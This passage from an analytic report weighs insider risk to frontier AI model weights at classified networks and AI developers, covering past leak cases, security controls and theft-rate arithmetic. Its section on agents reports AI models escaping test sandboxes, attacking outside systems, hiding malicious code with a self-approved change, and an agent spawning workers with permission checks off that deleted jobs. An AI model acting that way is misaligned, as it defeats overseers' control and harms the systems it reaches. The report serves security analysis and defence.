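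The quantity is again uncertain. Prosecutors first estimated about 50 terabytes, but the Associated Press (2019) reported that this estimate later fell significantly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019) records that he pleaded guilty to a single count of retaining national defence information. Officials never found proof that he had shared anything, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019).

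Martin seems to have been a hoarder rather than a spy, but his case is still not reassuring, because he changed employers and agencies many times and no security office noticed him. Kim Zetter reported in *Politico* in 2019 that the tip about him came from Kaspersky, the Russian security company, after its researchers received odd messages from a Twitter account they linked to him.

Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who worked on hacking tools, did much the same on a smaller scale. He took home what the Justice Department called "massive troves" of highly classified information and was sentenced to 66 months in prison. According to 2017 press reports, Russian hackers found NSA files on his home computer with the help of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Kaspersky denied helping Russian intelligence but acknowledged that its software had picked up NSA code from an American user's machine. If the reports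 are right, Pho unintentionally gave NSA tools to a foreign state. An employee who took weights home to experiment with them could expose them in the same way.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools online. One of them, released in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Windows. A month later somebody used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

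No government has publicly established where the Shadow Brokers got the files. Martin came under suspicion (Washington Examiner, *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents*, 2019), but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group, and it went on posting after his arrest. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were considering whether an NSA operator had left the tools on a computer outside the agency, where Russian hackers found them. The files in the first release appeared to date from 2013 or earlier, so the group or its source may have had them for about three years. Counting this as an insider theft from a classified network would be a mistake, because the files may instead have been exposed by somebody's carelessness on the open internet.

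### A thief with a buyer

Peter Williams is the insider who most resembles someone who might sell weights. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into devices, and sells them only to the US government and a few of its allies. Williams, an Australian who had earlier worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, had full access to the secure network where Trenchant kept its products.

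According to his guilty plea in October 2025, he stole at least eight components over about three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised itself as a supplier to the Russian government. He carried them out on a portable drive. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency and paid him about $1.3 million. L3Harris put its losses at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to a little over seven years.

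In October 2024 the company learned that a broker had one of its products, and it put Williams in charge of the investigation. He kept selling the company's products. By the time he confessed to the FBI in the summer of 2025, another employee had lost his job under suspicion.

Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, and the network belonged to a private company, so his case is only loosely part of the record of government custody and could equally serve as a warning about developers' clusters. It shows that a dangerous insider can be a senior manager rather than a junior technician. Williams was trusted to find the leak, and any control he oversaw was of little use against him. Something similar could happen at an enclave if one custodian supervised the others' logs.

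### Junior posts with wide access

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira are better known, but their cases say less about the theft of a single guarded file.

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a low-ranking Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables, along with war reports from military databases, and gave them to WikiLeaks. She needed no special technical rights for most of this, because ordinary users could open the files and copy them onto discs. The authorities found out in May, when a hacker she had confided in online reported her.

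Edward Snowden had greater technical access as a systems administrator for an NSA contractor in Hawaii, before he moved to another contractor. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee review found that he began downloading in bulk in the summer of 2012 and removed about 1.5 million documents. Nobody stopped him before the first newspaper stories appeared in June 2013. In December 2013, *The New York Times* reported that his site lacked the monitoring software the NSA had installed elsewhere, and that officials might never know everything he took. Four years later, the CIA's task force described almost the same failure.

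Jack Teixeira maintained communications equipment at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. From early 2022 he read intelligence unrelated to his work and shared it in an online chat group, first as typed summaries and later as photographs of documents. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that his supervisors had noticed suspicious behaviour several times and had not reported it fully. They once told him to stop looking so deeply into intelligence material, but he carried on. He kept his access to the network until his arrest in April 2023.

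### Cases caught early

Monitoring and investigation sometimes work. On 30 December 2019, the audit logs of a Secret network recorded a clear change in the behaviour of Mariam Thompson, a contract linguist for the US military in Iraq. She began opening files on human intelligence sources that she had no need to see, and opened about 57 over the next six weeks. The FBI arrested her before the end of February, and she later admitted passing information to a man with links to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The logs were useful because the files' names and subjects obviously did not fit her job. An administrator's backup of a model would not stand out in the same way.

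Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for disloyal insiders, so he probably knew how such monitoring works. The FBI says it received a tip in March 2025 that someone had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. An agent posed as a representative of that government, and the FBI arrested Laatsch in May. According to prosecutors, he had copied classified information by hand at his desk and carried the notes out. Copying by hand avoids controls on drives and printers, but it would not work for a model weights file containing a trillion numbers.

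In the sources used here, the newest public case is still only an accusation. In a January 2026 affidavit, the FBI (2026) swore that there was probable cause to think that a man named Perez-Lugones had unlawfully given classified defence information to Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes the case as an investigation into whether a government contractor leaked, and objects to the 14 January search of Natanson's home. The government has said she is not a target. Like most of the other cases, this one concerns information a person can read.

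### From documents and tools to weights

Most of these people could take the material because ordinary users needed access to it. Manning and Teixeira needed little more than an account, which would not normally have been enough to copy a model's weights. Of the people in the table, only Schulte, Snowden and Williams clearly had the kind of technical rights needed to steal weights, and three cases are a small basis for generalising.

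The difference in size makes the document cases even less relevant. *The Guardian* reported that Manning's diplomatic cables came to about 1.6 gigabytes of text. The 2-terabyte model is 1,250 times as large, so an outbound connection slow enough to delay its transfer for months might still have let the cables out in an afternoon.

Hacking tools are a better comparison, but a spy agency has to send them to other people's computers, where its opponents can find them. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the group had copied them from an attack it observed. People can use a model without sending its weights anywhere, so a host that keeps the weights in one place should lose them less easily than the NSA lost its tools.

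Stolen weights, however, may be a worse loss than leaked exploits. A software company can fix the flaw that a leaked exploit reveals, which gradually makes the exploit useless, but a developer can't fix a ​copied model in this way. Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that a model that could help someone do something terrible could still do so after its developer had released a better one.

The large number of people with clearances did not cause Schulte's theft. He was one of about 100 users of DevLAN, a network that almost none of the millions of cleared people could enter, and limiting access to so few did not prevent the theft. DevLAN had the isolation and modest size that advocates of enclaves want, but it lacked their rules on passwords, removable media and separation of duties. Some controls have become stricter since these thefts. The Pentagon restricted removable media after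 Manning, and the NSA began to require two administrators for some tasks after Snowden, but DevLAN still had no effective media controls in 2016.

The public record is also a biased sample, because it contains only thefts that somebody discovered. Schulte, Snowden, Manning and Teixeira all gave their material to people who published it or passed it around, which made discovery likely, and a spy would try to avoid that. The CIA's task force wrote that if Schulte had served a foreign state and nothing had been published, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. A careful spy can avoid being caught for many years. Among the insiders whom Pistillo and colleagues list, Robert Hanssen of the FBI worked for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency worked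 for Cuba for about 16 years. Both risked being caught each time they passed on secrets, but a spy who wanted a model's weights might need to make only one delivery.

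## How developers guard weights and what they have lost

AI companies have held frontier weights longer than the government has, but outsiders know less about the companies' security than about the government's. No trial has produced a description of a developer's cluster as detailed as the one Schulte's colleagues gave of DevLAN. Most public information comes from the companies' own documents, and companies have good reason to leave out anything that would help a thief.

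### Limits on traffic and access

Anthropic has published the most about how it guards weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the rules it adopted for Claude Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which added more than 100 security controls. One control, which Anthropic considers experimental, limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. It serves a similar purpose to the outbound cap in the SL5 draft standard. In May 2025 the limits were still "preliminary". Anthropic expected to tighten them over time until it would be very difficult to steal a whole model unnoticed, and thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

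An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission is temporary. These controls work well against a hacker with one stolen account, but less well if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit. They also only cover people who request access through Anthropic's system, and a technician who manages the underlying machine might not need to.

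Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger effort that began in early April 2026, after the company's security team decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This restricts which outside addresses a machine can contact, unlike a bandwidth limit, which caps how much it can send to permitted addresses.

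OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that its research environments blocked connections by default and could contact only approved addresses. Private network links helped keep that list short. Anthropic counts the same measure among its results for 2026, so some of its clusters were presumably more open until then. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that access to OpenAI's unreleased weights needed approval from several people, and that the company had other, undisclosed detection measures.

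OpenAI tightened its internal rules further in 2025. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes fingerprint scans at some office doors, separation between projects, and, for the most sensitive technology, computers that never connect to the internet. The weights of a model in public use cannot be kept only on such computers, so this measure can fully protect only unreleased models and research secrets.

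Less is public about insider programmes. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 that include internal clearance levels, a programme that encourages staff to report insider risks, office sweeps for hidden surveillance devices, and decoys such as fake model weights. Decoys are useful against administrators because nobody has a legitimate reason to copy them. Anthropic confirmed in its 2025 report that it uses decoys, but did not say whether any imitate weights.

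### The level each company aims at

| Company | Published aim for weight security | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, which should make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Leaves out sophisticated insiders and state operations aimed specifically at the company |
| Google DeepMind | "Security Level 2+" for models that could enable severe misuse | Google may judge a different level of security "adequate" |
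| OpenAI | Describes individual controls and does not appear to claim a RAND level | Keeps some detection measures secret |

Anthropic's level falls short of RAND's SL3 because it excludes insiders with significant access, whom RAND includes in its third class of attacker. The exclusion still applied in August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a company document. In that document, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet meet the standard needed to stop sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. It also listed ten controls on weights, including hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and restrictions on where cloud storage can be located. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

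Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes Security Level 2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept a model's security as adequate if, for example, it matches what other developers apply to models with similar abilities. If every developer has weak security, each could pass this test by citing the others. The company has set a higher target for much more capable models. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the framework's previous version required Security Level 4 for models able to automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

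Outsiders have checked some of these protections. Anthropic holds several certifications, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, which requires an auditor to examine whether a company's controls worked over a period. Outside auditors also reviewed its early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements. Google says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break in, but it has not published the results. OpenAI says independent auditors have validated its testing and monitoring, but this claim is about protecting business customers' data.

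An audit of procedures does not test whether a capable thief could get two terabytes of data out of the building, and nobody outside the three companies appears to have published such a test. Independent reviewers sometimes disagree with a company's conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used non-public material to examine another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. No comparable outside review of the weight security claims is public. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with unusually deep access, but has not said that they will examine weight security.

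### Why a company cluster is hard to isolate

A developer that sells a model over the internet can't set a bandwidth limit below its legitimate outgoing traffic, and a careful thief would try to hide in the normal variation. The public cluster in the earlier example returned a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes, a second. A thief who increased that traffic by 10 per cent could take a 2-terabyte model in 58 days. With an increase of 1 per cent, the theft would take about 19 months. Whether anyone would notice depends on how steady the traffic is and how closely the company watches each connection.

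Some legitimate transfers also look like theft. When a company starts serving a model from a new site, it has to send all the weights there. The limit therefore needs an exception for large transfers, and anyone who can authorise that exception could use it to let the weights be stolen. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects this problem to grow because new computing sites are opening at several providers, some with less mature security than others. Anthropic is also building its own data centres. On 19 October 2026 it added goals for their physical security and for the security of machines it manages directly, as part of a wider programme due by July 2027. Owning data centres will make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies' staff, but it will have to find its own guards, repair technicians and host administrators.

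Researchers are another source of pressure. They train new versions of a model and examine its inner workings, often several times a day, and waiting a day for approval could stop an experiment. Some OpenAI staff found the early project restrictions almost impossible to work with. One person told the *Financial Times*, "You either had everything or nothing." The company has since refined the rules, according to Maginative.

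In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation slowed people down. It now plans to run models for inference, the work of answering prompts, in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not have matching physical security, so they fell well short of the enclaves in the SL5 draft. Still, the change between May and October suggests that isolation is less impractical than the company first thought, at least for some of its work.

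Developers also recruit worldwide, and most of their staff have no clearance, so nobody has checked them against intelligence files. According to rud.is, about 50,000 people at outside vendors, vetted only by those vendors, helped provide human feedback on Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. They could send prompts but had no access to the weights, so they should be compared with a classified network's ordinary users rather than its administrators.

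### Host administrators at the cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Anthropic's weights, which led to a public argument about whether Anthropic's security promises protect against those companies' staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. It widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says it had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

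*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the premise that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the ASL-3 rules.) The post argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams but probably could not stop one that worked for a company hosting its weights. Google, for example, is both a host and a competitor.

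The definition of a sophisticated insider, read literally, covers a cloud company's data centre managers, because they can reach machines that process weights. On that reading, Anthropic would have kept its promise only because the promise excluded many people it does not employ. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion had thought the exclusion applied only to people with authorised access to the weights. Under that narrower exclusion, ASL-3 does cover most cloud staff and is much harder to achieve. The employee believed that Anthropic had achieved it, but had not followed all the details of how the company vetted its partners' controls and could not explain the wording.

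Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also left a note on the post. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections apply to all the cloud platforms it uses. It requires hosts to have equivalent controls, including separation from other customers, protection against the hosts' own insiders, audit logs and approval rules for access to model deployments.

A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which has no administrator account that lets employees log in and read customers' data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. If the system works as described, an Amazon technician has much less power than the host administrators at a carelessly run site. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have long found ways around such protections, and guessed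 that a moderately sophisticated team could extract decrypted weights from a typical rack. He thought hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to get Anthropic's weights.

The review of Nitro is better evidence than either side's guess, but it covers one company's system and mainly examines what an employee can do by logging in. Physical attacks remain a general weakness of commercial confidential computing. The argument also applies to a cloud provider's classified region, where the host administrators hold clearances but may use much the same equipment. A barrier that keeps a provider's staff out of customers' data would be useful in both places, and clearances matter most if that barrier fails.

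### Thefts of secrets

The known thefts from AI companies involve files, messages and access to models. The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because a jury has convicted him. He helped write software for the company's AI data centres and could access confidential information about their chips and networks. Prosecutors say that in May 2022 he began copying text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing the copying. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China.

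Google discovered the main series of uploads around the start of 2024, about 19 months after it began. By then it had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took thousands of pages, but his method, like Laatsch's handwritten notes, would not work for weights. The long delay is more relevant, because Google is one of the world's best-defended technology companies and still needed a clue from outside its network to find most of the uploads.

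The case of Xuechen Li is less settled. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI said he had admitted taking files and trying to conceal it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The public allegations concern trade secrets and do not establish that anyone took a model's weights.

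In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies. The breach supports his concern about research secrets, but it also suggests that OpenAI isolated its weights better than its internal messages.

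In 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them send prompts to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, a powerful unreleased model, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic found out in April through an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said nobody reached the weights or customer data. The contractors could use the model only through the key, so they lost access when Anthropic cancelled it.

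Rivals can also train their own models to imitate a developer's answers, which is called distillation. rud.is reports that Anthropic counts such an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitator noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, Anthropic shows users only a summary of its model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text the main model writes between actions. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them. Distillation is not weight theft, but as companies close off such routes, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own report.

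### Agents that got past the boundary

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. The models were agents, which can run programs and take many steps on their own, and testers had switched off safeguards that would normally stop them from hacking. No one has reported that any of them took weights. The incidents are mainly evidence about whether the networks around AI models are as isolated as their operators believe.

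In OpenAI's case, its agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox, a confined environment for running programs, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic took OpenAI's disclosure as a sign that it should strengthen its own sandboxes as well as check their settings.

Anthropic's three incidents had a simpler cause. An outside evaluator's environment had been misconfigured to allow internet access, so Claude did not need to break out. The prompts had told Claude that it had no connection, and in one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration as its one layer of defence. It now asks evaluators to check before every test that the sandbox can connect only to the model's own interface. It also reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking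 out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, though models had used various configuration mistakes inside.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is weaker evidence about isolation, because the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. The test shows what a model can do with an internet connection, and the same skill might help a model attack a developer's cluster from within.

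None of these agents was necessarily close to any weights. An outside evaluator normally sends prompts to a model that runs on the developer's machines, so an agent that escapes from the evaluator's network has still not reached the machines that hold the weights. An agent working inside the developer's own cluster is a more direct concern. In one case that rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made it start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Monitoring did not cover any of these agents, and Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

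Members of Congress asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar listed this among the questions the company had not fully answered. Without a full answer, outsiders cannot judge how many further barriers stand between an escaped agent and the weights.

The incidents do show one advantage of an air gap. An agent that escapes from a sandbox on an air-gapped network may reach other machines there, including ones with government secrets, but it does not reach the internet. A developer whose sandbox shares a building with internet-connected machines depends on software settings to keep the two apart, and in the summer of 2026 both a software flaw and a wrong setting let models through. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and deployed a program that blocks escape attempts.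 OpenAI has announced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Weights of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model did leak, but only after the companies had shared them with outsiders. The lack of known thefts is the best evidence for developers' present arrangements, because they have run valuable models on internet-connected clusters for several years and many capable people have had reason to steal them.

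Its value depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, five separate thefts would all stay hidden about a third of the time. If the chance were one in twenty, all five would stay hidden more than three quarters of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, but the incidents above give some reason to think it is low. Google missed most of Ding's copying for well over a year, and OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for a similar period. Anthropic needed a tip to discover what the contractors were doing. It identified its three agent incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

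A company with good bandwidth limits and complete logs can take some comfort from finding no sign of theft, since files as large as weights should rarely move. But a thief who copied a backup at a hosting site might never appear in the developer's logs, and a state that wanted a model for its own intelligence work could run it in secret for years. There is no publicly known theft of weights from the US government's classified networks either, but the government has held frontier models there for only about two years and would probably classify any theft.

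## Counting insiders: numbers of people and rates of theft

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed from either kind of network, so the two can't be compared by counting thefts. Critics of classified networks point to how many people have access, and defenders reply that the government has checked those people more thoroughly than a company could. Critics are arguing about the number of insiders and defenders about the rate at which insiders steal, and the expected number of thefts depends on both.

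### A formula for insider risk

Let N be the number of people with a workable path to the weights. It includes host administrators, people who manage keys or backups, and anyone else who could make a usable copy, but not people who can only type prompts. Let q be the chance that any one of them tries to steal the weights in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance P of at least one successful theft in a year is then

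P = 1 − (1 − qs)^N

The chance that a particular person steals the weights is q × s, so the chance that at least one of N people does is P = 1 − (1 − qs)^N. When P is small, it is close to N × q × s. The formula assumes that everyone has the same q and s and acts independently.

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Site | N | q | s | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified host | 400 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
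| Developer | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Classified host with much wider access | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 22% |

The first host has four times as many insiders as the developer, but each is a quarter as likely to try to steal the weights, so the two risks are equal. Giving more people access raises the host's risk to 22 per cent, even if each person is no more likely to try.

A yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to about 9.5 per cent over ten years. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that insider threats may be improbable on any one day but are quite likely over time. A single model may be out of date long before the ten years are up, but the site will probably be holding its successors.

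Nevo made a similar calculation in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He doubted that the head of any leading AI company had 50 employees whom they could be at least 98 per cent confident would not steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none would leak the weights is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. The 2 per cent reflects the limit on how well an employer can know people, and Nevo did not tie it to any period. If it were a yearly rate, a developer with 100 people would face an 87 per cent risk every year, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of known thefts unless nearly all thefts have stayed hidden.

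### What a two-person rule is worth

If each of 400 people has a 1 in 20,000 chance (q) of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 2 per cent. If a theft needs two people, there are 79,800 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a particular pair independently try in the same year is 1 in 400 million. The chance that at least one pair does so is about 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the chance when a theft needs only one person.

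Two people who turn in different years can still be active at the same time. If everyone who turned stayed in place for five years, the chance that two were active at any given moment would be nearly 0.5 per cent. They would also have to find each other, which is difficult when both are hiding, though a foreign intelligence service that had recruited both could introduce them.

The larger problem is that one thief can recruit another. Suppose that someone who has turned has a 1 in 10 chance of recruiting a colleague with the necessary access. The risk of a recruited pair is then 2 per cent times one tenth, or 0.2 per cent, which is ten times the risk of two people turning independently. Recruited pairs are the greater risk whenever the chance of recruiting a colleague is above 1 in 100.

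The best public evidence on how spies begin comes from the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 27 were recruited, 11 of them by friends or relatives. In an earlier case, Marta Velazquez recruited her fellow student Ana Montes to spy for Cuba.

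Many of the partnerships in Herbig's study would not have defeated a two-person rule, because only one partner had access. Of all 209 offenders, 62 had no clearance when they began, and 21 of these relied on an accomplice with access to classified information. A thief facing a two-person rule has to recruit one of a few particular colleagues, any of whom might report the approach. The rule is therefore probably worth having even where the 0.02 per cent figure is far too optimistic.

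### How often cleared people are caught

Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, 37 held a clearance when they began spying, or about 1.4 a year from 1990 to 2015. ClearanceJobs (2017) put the cleared workforce at more than 3 million. These figures give a rough rate: each year, about 1 cleared person in 2.1 million starts spying and is eventually identified.

The rate is higher for people with more sensitive access. Twenty-six of the 37 had Top Secret clearances, an average of one a year. That is an annual rate of 1 in 1.25 million, based on the number of people who had Top Secret access in 2019. The rate for all 37 cases would be about 1 in 3 million a year if it were based on everyone eligible for a clearance, with or without current access.

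A second PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), implies a similar rate. It examined 83 people who had deliberately removed Defense Department material without permission, all arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. At least 53 had a clearance when they began, or about 1.7 a year. That is about 1 a year for every 1.4 million people, based on the roughly 2.3 million who now have access at the department. The two studies share some cases, including Montes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were separate.

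Yearly rates varied widely around these averages. According to *Espionage*, an essay on why people spy, nearly a dozen new cases a year were coming to light by 1985. Eleven cases a year among 3 million people would be about 1 in 270,000 annually.

If q is 1 in 2.1 million and s is 0.5, the yearly risk is about 0.01 per cent with 400 people and still only 0.24 per cent with 10,000. The size of the workforce would therefore hardly matter if the rate for known spies applied to host administrators.

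### Reasons to expect a higher rate

That rate is probably far too low for people who can copy a frontier model. It includes only identified spies, and identifying one can take decades. Velazquez became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the US government did not publicly accuse her until 2013. Nobody knows what fraction of spies investigators find, but if it is one in ten, the true rate would be about 1 in 210,000.

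The counts also mix different offences. Only 78 per cent of Herbig's most recent group committed what she calls classic espionage, passing protected defence information, usually classified, to a foreign government. The rest include leakers such as Manning and Snowden, people who broke export laws and unregistered foreign agents. Counting leakers is partly justified for weights, because publishing a model online would be at least as bad as selling it to one government. However, someone who wants to expose government wrongdoing has much less reason to take a model than to take documents.

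A more serious fault is that few of these people were administrators, and neither study gives a separate rate for people with privileged access. Snowden was one of roughly 1,000 system administrators at the NSA. If the agency had employed that many for ten years and he was the only thief, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 a year, about 200 times the rate for all cleared people. This crude estimate exaggerates the risk because it uses a group chosen for containing a known thief. Including administrators at agencies with no known thefts would lower the rate, but there is no public count of them.

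A frontier model may also attract more effort than most secrets. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), a Cato Institute study, cites economists who estimated that industrial spying was worth about €4.6 billion to East Germany in 1988, when the country was spending about €6.4 million a year on it. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains. A state expecting a similar return would have good reason to concentrate on a few people near an exceptionally valuable file.

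It could also offer them far more than most past spies received. Sixty-eight per cent of Herbig's most recent group received no payment. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that frontier weights were worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. But he thought a skilled recruiter would rarely begin with a crude bribe. The recruiter might tell an employee who wants AI open to everyone that a theft would serve that cause, or ask for small favours and later threaten to reveal them.

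If investigators find one thief in ten, and the value of weights makes people ten times as likely to try, the rate for all cleared people rises from 1 in 2.1 million to 1 in 21,000. That is close to the host's invented rate in the first table, but both factors of ten are guesses. If each were three, the rate would be about 1 in 230,000.

### Recruits, volunteers and the size of the workforce

The formula also treats q as independent of N, which can be misleading. Suppose a foreign intelligence service can make ten approaches a year at each site, and each approach has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a thief. It would recruit an average of one person every 50 years at each site. That makes q 1 in 5,000 at a site with 100 people and 1 in 20,000 at a site with 400. These are the same rates as in the first table, even though the two workforces are equally loyal.

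If every thief were recruited, and recruiters made a fixed number of approaches, a larger workforce would add little risk beyond giving them more people to choose from. Cutting N would also help less, because the same recruiters would concentrate on fewer people. Nevo nevertheless argued for authorising fewer people, because he saw recruitment as a "numbers game" in which an attacker cannot get to everyone.

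Most known spies volunteered. Of the 66 people in Herbig's most recent group whose route into espionage is known, 39 volunteered and foreign intelligence services recruited 16. Jaros and colleagues counted about twice as many volunteers as recruits. The number of volunteers should rise with the number of people who have access, so critics are right to care about that number. But volunteers may be easier to catch, because many contact an embassy that the FBI is watching, so these counts may under-represent recruits.

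### The chance that an attempt succeeds

In Herbig's most recent group of offenders, 72 per cent passed on information before anyone stopped them, compared with 61 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 91 per cent of those who began earlier. The true share is probably higher, because the data includes every spy who was intercepted but presumably omits many who succeeded. Few of these offenders had to remove anything as large as a model's weights.

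Jaros and colleagues found information on how 45 people removed material. Seventeen carried it out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. Ten used email or fax, and ten memorised it. To take weights from an air-gapped network, a thief would usually have to carry them out in a bag or under their clothes.

In 1985 a Pentagon commission recommended that all bags entering or leaving Defense Department sites be subject to search. The department did not adopt the recommendation, and Jaros and colleagues presume it was impractical, since more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon each day. They recommend random physical inspections where possible. A model host with 400 staff could search everyone who came near the machines, so a small workforce can lower s as well as N.

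### Rates at technology companies

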